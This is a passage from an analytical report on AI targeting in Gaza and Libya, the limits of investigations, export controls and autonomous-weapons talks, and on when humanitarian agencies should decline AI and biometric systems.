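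The ICRC also says software could help protect civilians by gathering public information about where they are or suggesting a weapon that would harm fewer of them. But if an army accepts too many civilian deaths for each fighter it kills, faster software will apply that policy to more people. The ICRC has made 16 preliminary recommendations, including testing, training on automation bias and reviews after attacks, but an army would have to carry them out itself.

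### Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, gives the most detailed account of such a system in use. The officers described Lavender as software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in those weeks.

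If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number could be anywhere from 2,400 to 5,000. The check that the target was male would have caught only the women. The review times also matter:

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours} \qquad 37{,}000 \times 45 \text{ minutes} = 27{,}750 \text{ hours}$$

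One officer working 40 hours a week could review the list in about five weeks at 20 seconds a name. At 45 minutes a name, the time allowed for checking a fraud flag in the SAFE AI example, the review would take more than 13 years. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so these figures do not measure deaths. But an army that wants thousands of targets quickly has to shorten the review or employ far more reviewers.

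The sample also goes out of date. As with aid formulas, people chose the cut-off, and Abraham's sources said the number of suspects changed with it. Lowering the cut-off adds people identified with less confidence, so the 90% figure would no longer apply. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

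Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other tools: the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack; "Where's Daddy?", which tracks when a marked person is at a particular place, often the family home; and a system that uses phone data to estimate how many people have left an area. It concluded that all four rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The army disputes much of this. In a statement published by the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must assess each target individually. The IDF (2024) presents the Gospel as one of its data tools for helping analysts and making military activity more precise. It also told the Washington Post, in an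 article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that these tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an individual assessment in its written procedures while its officers spend 20 seconds on each one. Abraham's sources had direct knowledge and gave specific accounts, which are strong evidence of what happened in their units but weaker evidence about the whole army or later stages of the war. In its release *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The army could largely settle the dispute by letting an independent investigator see how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

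Some critics think the law has already been broken. In a September interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that reached this conclusion about Lavender. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, investigators who examine one strike at a time could miss the problem. They would also need to examine the cut-off, the error rate the army accepted and the limits it set on civilian deaths.

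By September 2026, Israel's own justice system had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 2023, according to *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (Owen, 2026).

### Libya

Little evidence supports the common description of the Libyan case as the first attack by an autonomous weapon. In March 2020, forces supporting Libya's UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones had hunted down the retreating troops. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage, which attributes the attacks to combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can fly under manual control or autonomously.

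Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which kind of drone attacked whom. The panel also said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, but someone may still have been controlling them that day. It did not say whether the autonomous weapons killed anyone, as an NPR report carried by GPB pointed out. The New York Times noted in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* that the panel's report did not mention casualties at all. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not choose and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

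Wreckage can identify a drone's model and maker, but a Kargu-2 that a person steered into a lorry leaves much the same debris as one that found the lorry on its own. Only the drone's memory or the operator's control station would show which had happened. The panel did not need to know, because it was monitoring an arms embargo, and for that the drone's presence in Libya and its supplier mattered more.

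### Who can investigate from outside?

Someone investigating AI targeting would want the system logs, which record the input data, the score and cut-off, the software version, and who approved the result and when. The army or armed group normally holds these logs.

| Body | What it has to establish | Can it get the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel of experts | Who broke an embargo or other UN sanctions | Only if a state volunteers them or someone recovers a device |
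| Commission of inquiry | Reasonable grounds to believe that violations occurred | Only from a willing government or a leak |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | An individual's guilt beyond reasonable doubt | It can request them, but it has no police to seize them |
| Courts in the supplier's country | That a company or the government broke the law there | A supplier's records, yes; the army's, rarely |
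| Export licensing offices | The risk of serious violations, before delivery | Only if the licence requires it |

UN panels can be very good at tracing equipment through photographs, serial numbers, shipping documents and interviews. But they exist only where the Security Council has imposed sanctions, and none covers Gaza. Any permanent member can also end a panel by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did in 2024 with the panel that monitored North Korea.

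The UN Human Rights Council can create a commission of inquiry by majority vote, so no state has a veto. Its commission on Israel and the Palestinian territories has worked since 2021, although Israel refuses to cooperate with it. In September 2025 the commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejects. It relied on evidence such as officials' statements and the pattern of military conduct, which shows that investigators can reach conclusions about a campaign without seeing the military's software. They would find it much harder to show why a particular family's house was on a target list.

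The ICC can imprison people, so its judges demand stronger evidence. In November 2024 they issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister Yoav Gallant, mainly over the use of starvation as a method of war. The judges said the prosecution's material allowed them to make findings on only two incidents of deliberate attacks against civilians. Israel is not a member of the court and is very unlikely to hand over targeting records. Even member states, which must cooperate, can withhold information to protect national security. A former officer with copies of the records might therefore be the prosecutor's best source.

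The prosecutor has had more success with visible crimes. In 2017 the court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in Haftar's forces, largely on the basis of videos that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering their execution. He was killed in 2021 before he could be tried. There would be no such video evidence against an officer who took 20 seconds to approve a bad recommendation from an AI system.

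### Courts and export controls in the supplier's country

Judges in a supplier's country can order searches that UN investigators cannot. In 2016 a family from Gaza filed a criminal complaint in Paris against Exxelia, a French components maker, over a 2014 strike that killed three children. Debris from the missile included a sensor marked with a French manufacturer's name, and an investigating judge took up the case. Software leaves no labelled debris, so a family would rarely know which company to accuse.

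Cloud companies may hold useful records about the armies they serve. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the army was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Microsoft relied on its own business records and said it had not looked at the customer's content. A court could use such records to show how much storage and AI an army bought, but probably not whom it targeted.

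Governments can also refuse to license an export. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide or certain war crimes, and otherwise requires it to assess the risk. A licensing officer can act on reports of past abuses without proof about an individual strike. In April 2021 Canada cancelled permits for drone cameras after finding that Turkey had let Azerbaijan use them in its war over Nagorno-Karabakh. But Turkey had begun making its own cameras, and Canada reopened sales in 2024, after Turkey agreed to let Sweden join NATO.

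Courts can review arms export decisions, within limits. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court set that order aside in October 2025 and told the government to reassess the licence itself.

Export controls are poorly suited to software. The treaty lists tanks, aircraft, missiles and other hardware, along with parts and ammunition, but does not mention stand-alone software. Many countries control specially designed military software under their own rules, but those rules usually don't cover ordinary cloud storage or general-purpose AI models. By all accounts, the Israeli army built Lavender itself, so no foreign government had a finished system to license.

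Exporters could still attach conditions to what they sell. A licence for an armed drone could require the buyer to keep logs for ten years and let the exporting state inspect them after a reported violation. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, reports that the treaty's members are preparing a five-year strategy for adoption by 2027, which gives them an opportunity to discuss such terms. But a government that profits from arms sales has a reason not to ask its customers for logs that could contain evidence of war crimes.

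### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The chair of an expert group told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted a report in September after three years of work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding protocol at the November review conference. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

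The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement to continue discussions for two years.

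The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its regret seems justified, because either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

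Even the treaty that the seven states wanted might not have covered Lavender. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and in Gaza an officer approved each target, however briefly. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until there are rules for them. No state has to comply, and the armies that rely most on such systems have the least reason to stop using them.

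Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the talks to a forum that does not require consensus. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. A similar vote on autonomous weapons would get around a Russian or American veto, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it chose to join.

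## When should an AI system not be deployed at all?

An aid agency can turn down new software more easily than an army can, because it isn't competing with an enemy to adopt it. Yet organisations rarely forgo a new tool altogether, according to *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 scoping review. Its example of one that did is Oxfam, which paused its use of biometrics in 2015.

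Some people in the aid sector want agencies to adopt AI now, with safeguards. Others want agencies to build accountability first. A smaller group would refuse certain uses even with safeguards.

### Adopt now, with safeguards

Annan's case for AI starts from the aid cuts. As clinics close, Annan expects hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of preventable deaths by 2030. De Silva and colleagues also forecast millions of avoidable deaths from the cuts, according to extracts in HIFA's *Lancet Global Health* (2026). An agency that waits for better rules is therefore also taking a risk. *AI in the Era of Humanitarian Reset*, from the German research institute IFHV, asks whether the communities that agencies serve would be harmed if the agencies did not explore these tools.

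But the forecast deaths come from the loss of money, and software can replace only part of it. The IRC's simplified treatment for malnourished children costs 20% less than the standard one, so the same budget treats a quarter more children:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.20} = 1.25$$

That saving comes from a simpler treatment, not from AI. Annan says slow, error-prone paperwork is holding the programme back, so the IRC is testing software that reads photographed records and flags children who have dropped out of care. If it works, the software could save many lives without controlling anyone's ration.

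Annan also sets conditions, saying people in crisis should "never be anyone's test case". The IRC has a team that tries to break each tool before any client uses it.

Staff may use AI even if headquarters refuses it. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) describes how informal use already outpaces organisations' strategies and rules. An agency that bans chatbots may only push its staff onto private accounts, where the agency can see less of what they do.

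### Build accountability first

In the *Lancet Digital Health*, Shreenik Kundu and colleagues argued that ethical AI could help agencies cope with shortages by improving how they collect and analyse data. They also warned that models make things up and perform badly in Indigenous and other poorly documented languages. In their reply, *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham found the case for AI convincing but thought the harder question was who controls the data and the decisions.

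Their own tests show why this matters even for a tool that only summarises interviews. Language models did reasonably well when people stated a need directly, such as food or shelter, but worse when fear, stigma or culture shaped what people said, as with discrimination or physical safety. An agency relying on such summaries could correctly count the people who are hungry but miss women who are afraid of a camp guard.

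Vinck and Pham say a system that determines who gets aid should not go ahead unless people can appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result. They add that reviewers must understand the system's limits.

McElhinney, in *Community-in-the-loop*, wants affected people to help design and oversee these systems, and to influence the "red lines" in high-risk settings. A human in the loop could simply be a technical adviser at headquarters. McElhinney also wants agencies to tell people when AI materially influences a decision about them. But McElhinney regards it as settled that agencies will use AI and asks only how. That makes consultation less meaningful, because refugees who can shape a system but not reject it have little leverage. (The SAFE AI framework, which McElhinney helped to write, does list conditions for refusing to deploy.)

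Kapila (2026) describes two Rohingya refugees in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid*. Razia lost her place on a food register by mistake, and a chatbot got her reinstated within a day by passing her case to a person who could decide it. Azmat, an elderly man, could not update his biometrics and lost his aid with no one to turn to. Kapila gives no source for either story, so they can only illustrate the point. Vinck and Pham's condition would have allowed Razia's chatbot and blocked the system that cut off Azmat.

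If a simple formula counts as AI, applying the condition strictly would also have stopped the 2026 cash round for refugees in Lebanon, because families had no separate appeal. Cancelling the round would have helped nobody, and if WFP had chosen families by lottery or a few simple criteria, they would not have had an appeal either. The condition makes more sense if it covers every method of selection, including selection by a committee.

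### Refuse some uses

Oxfam meant its pause to last two years. It was still in force in 2019, according to Devex's *Biometrics use is becoming routine. Can regulation catch up*, and ended only with a new policy in May 2021.

Oxfam commissioned research on biometrics from The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises on data and technology. The resulting report, *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (2018), concluded that the risks far outweighed the benefits in almost all cases. The researchers found gains in Jordan, where UNHCR's iris scans spared refugees a months-long wait for the papers they needed to open a bank account. But they found no public comparison of the cost of biometrics with the cost of fraud, and only a few situations where no other method would work. They also thought that, unlike with other digital tools, agencies could not repair the harm afterward. The Engine Room looked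 again in 2023 and still found little evidence of a clear benefit.

The pause was hard to keep up because donors and partners who already used biometrics were pushing Oxfam towards them, its head of information security, James Eaton-Lee, said in Biometric Update's *More education needed for biometrics ethics in humanitarian context*. He added that it is difficult to hold a negative position "when you don't know what safe looks like".

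Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs* describes the seven principles and red lines in the policy that replaced Oxfam's pause. Staff need a defined use and a storage plan before they collect anything, people must have a real choice wherever consent is possible, and nobody may store biometric data at field level. Oxfam's Elizabeth Shaughnessy said the charity has to plan for "at least a lifetime", because people keep their fingerprints long after a contract ends. Oxfam GB (2025) still lists the policy among its rules. Oxfam moved from refusing biometrics to allowing them on strict conditions, which is close to Vinck and Pham's position. Its six years without biometrics suggest that a large charity can manage without them, though Oxfam could sometimes rely on partners who did the scanning.

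Digital rights groups asked for more in 2019, when they wrote to aid bodies and donors calling for a moratorium on biometric authentication until someone could prove it "completely safe", according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups call for moratorium on biometrics in digital ID systems*. No system, including a paper list, could meet that standard.

In June 2021, Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 other organisations demanded a ban on facial recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. In the text that AlgorithmWatch published, the signatories rejected a moratorium because they thought further study would only confirm that the technology was incompatible with human rights. Their demand concerns publicly accessible spaces, so it would cover a camera that scans everyone in a food queue, but it isn't aimed at a check that compares one woman at the counter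 with her own record.

Eckard and Schertzer (2026), in *Humanitarians, beware the lure of artificial intelligence*, extend the argument to commercial chatbots. They think internal AI policies are necessary but can only patch tools whose makers have different aims from aid workers. Their best argument is that, although a single harmless question reveals little, years of questions from many agencies could let the provider, or someone who breaks into its systems, work out where an agency operates and with whom. They also warn that the United States could order American suppliers to cut off an organisation's access.

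An agency can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own servers, if it can afford the staff. Eckard and Schertzer are less convincing when they claim that checking a chatbot's answers takes as long as ordinary research. In the IRC's trial, staff reported working much faster even though a person reviewed every reply.

### Compared with what?

Agencies that reject an AI system still need a way to choose who receives aid, and older methods fail too. In Yemen, a local partner diverted food without using an algorithm. A village elder who keeps a paper list can omit a rival's family every month without any record of it.

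Paper lists also go out of date. In Biometric Update's *'You cannot trust a vendor'*, the relief director of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, explained that it had found families had no incentive to report deaths or departures. The agency sent staff to survey everyone instead, until a donor questioned the cost and withdrew.

The human alternative to an AI system may no longer exist. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in* describes how the closure of USAID shut down FEWS NET, which forecast food crises up to nine months ahead. FEWS NET resumed publishing later in 2025, but the choice between an AI forecast and human analysts still depends partly on whether donors will keep paying the analysts.

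The comparison should therefore be with what the agency would actually do without the system, at the same cost. Advocates of adoption are right about this, but they often hold the evidence that others would need to make the comparison. Access Now complains that secret contracts prevent anyone from testing whether biometrics reduce fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Access Now argues humanitarian biometrics need more transparency rules*. An agency that claims its system is better than the paper list should publish the error rates of both.

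### Mistakes that last, and who pays for them

Two methods can make the same number of mistakes and still differ greatly in the harm they do, because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A moderator can correct a bad chatbot answer before it goes out, and an agency can make up a missed ration, although not always before a child falls ill. But if an army copies refugees' iris scans, the refugees cannot change their irises.

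The strongest argument against refusing to deploy an AI system is that delay can also do permanent harm. If a child dies of measles because nobody knew where to send the vaccine, no later safeguard can undo the death. The permanence of biometric harm is therefore not enough by itself to rule out deployment. It matters most when another method would do nearly as much good.

The refugees in Kakuma who advised CDAC at the start of the SAFE AI project asked who bears the consequences when a system fails. The IRC bears the consequences of most of its assistant's errors, because its moderators spend time catching them. Azmat bore the consequences of the error in his case. An agency can often take the burden back on itself by handing over the food first and settling doubts afterwards. It will feed a few impostors, but it can absorb that loss more easily than a hungry family can go without food.

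### Face matching in a town near the front line

Suppose an agency distributes food in a town that the government holds but an armed group may take within a year. A local committee keeps a paper list of 8,000 households, and the agency believes that 640 of the names are fake. A company offers to photograph all 20,000 adults, store their faces in a central database, and check each person who collects food against it. These figures are invented.

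By a simple count of mistakes, the agency should accept. Removing the fake names would free 640 rations a month for real families that the list left out. In Stragapede and colleagues' Ethiopian test, face matching at the stricter setting failed to recognise 5.7% of people. At that rate, there would be about 420 failures a month among the 7,360 real households. If staff corrected nine in ten of them on the spot, about 42 families would go home with nothing.

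Sébastien Marcel, a Swiss biometrics researcher, advises agencies to have an independent party test a vendor's product. This agency could run the cameras alongside the paper list for two months and feed everyone regardless of the software's results, so that nobody goes hungry because of the test.

The agency could also meet Vinck and Pham's conditions by opening an appeals desk, staffing it with people from outside the committee, and letting the townspeople set red lines. But if the armed group arrives, the staff will probably leave and the desk will close, while the database will remain without the people who safeguarded it.

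Oxfam's policy would keep the data out of the town, but the group could still demand a copy in return for letting food trucks through.

Much depends on what else the agency could do. Say that outside staff re-register the town in person, give each family a ration card with a photograph or a template stored on it, and in doing so remove 440 of the 640 fake names. The central database would then add only 200 rations a month. If the chance of the town falling is 30%, and the group would get the database if it did, a year's comparison is:

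$$\text{extra rations} = 12 \times 200 = 2{,}400 \qquad \text{expected people exposed} = 0.3 \times 20{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The database would expose an expected two and a half people for each extra monthly ration. Most of them would come to no harm, since the group might care only about former soldiers and officials, and it could find some faces on social media anyway. But the exposure would be permanent, while each ration lasts only a month, so the agency should issue the cards and refuse the database. If the chance of losing the town were 1%, the expected number exposed would drop to 200, or one person for every 12 rations, and the database would be much easier to justify.

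UNRWA faced a similar choice in Lebanon. It had equipment, software and trained staff for iris scanning ready in four months, but refugees feared that the data would leak or that the agency would use the scans to announce a lower number of refugees. After months of stand-off, UNRWA and some of its donors dropped the scans. Instead, refugees would go online, have a live photograph matched to an identity document, and receive a QR code. The relief director expected this to cost more and stop slightly less fraud, but thought it came "pretty close". The refugees got a less intrusive system because they objected together, whereas one person refusing alone might have lost the aid. For this reason, Aziz argues in *Rethinking digital humanitarianism* that people must be able to opt out and keep essential services.

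### Four questions to ask before deployment

**Can the agency destroy the data in time?** The agency should rehearse and time the deletion, including backups and any copies that partners, contractors and donors hold. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, which the German occupiers were using to hunt for Jews, but destroyed only about 15% of the cards. Destruction can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. As Kabul fell in 2021, American embassy staff destroyed sensitive papers, including passports that some Afghans had handed in with their visa applications. Storing data on a card that each person holds avoids part of this problem, because the holder can decide whether to keep it or burn it.

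**Would a simpler method achieve most of the benefit?** The agency has to compare the system with what the old method would achieve with the same funding. In the town, much of the gain came from sending outside staff to re-register people, and the company would have credited that gain to its cameras.

**Can a person appeal, and still eat while the appeal is pending?** Money can fix a failure here more easily than on the other three questions, so a "no" is usually a reason to delay a system rather than abandon it.

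The agency should name someone outside the territory with the authority to switch the system off if control of the territory changes, and write down when they will do so and how they will warn the people whose data it holds. Human Rights Watch found no such arrangement for the Afghan databases. If the new authorities would inherit the system, the agency should not build it. ICRC (2019) similarly bars its staff from collecting biometric data if they cannot mitigate the harm it might cause.

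The IRC's record-reading software would probably pass all four tests if unauthorized people can't access its records, because clinics can go back to paper and nobody loses treatment over a misread number. A system that passed in a quiet year can fail when the front line moves, so an agency has to repeat the tests while its staff can still reach the server.
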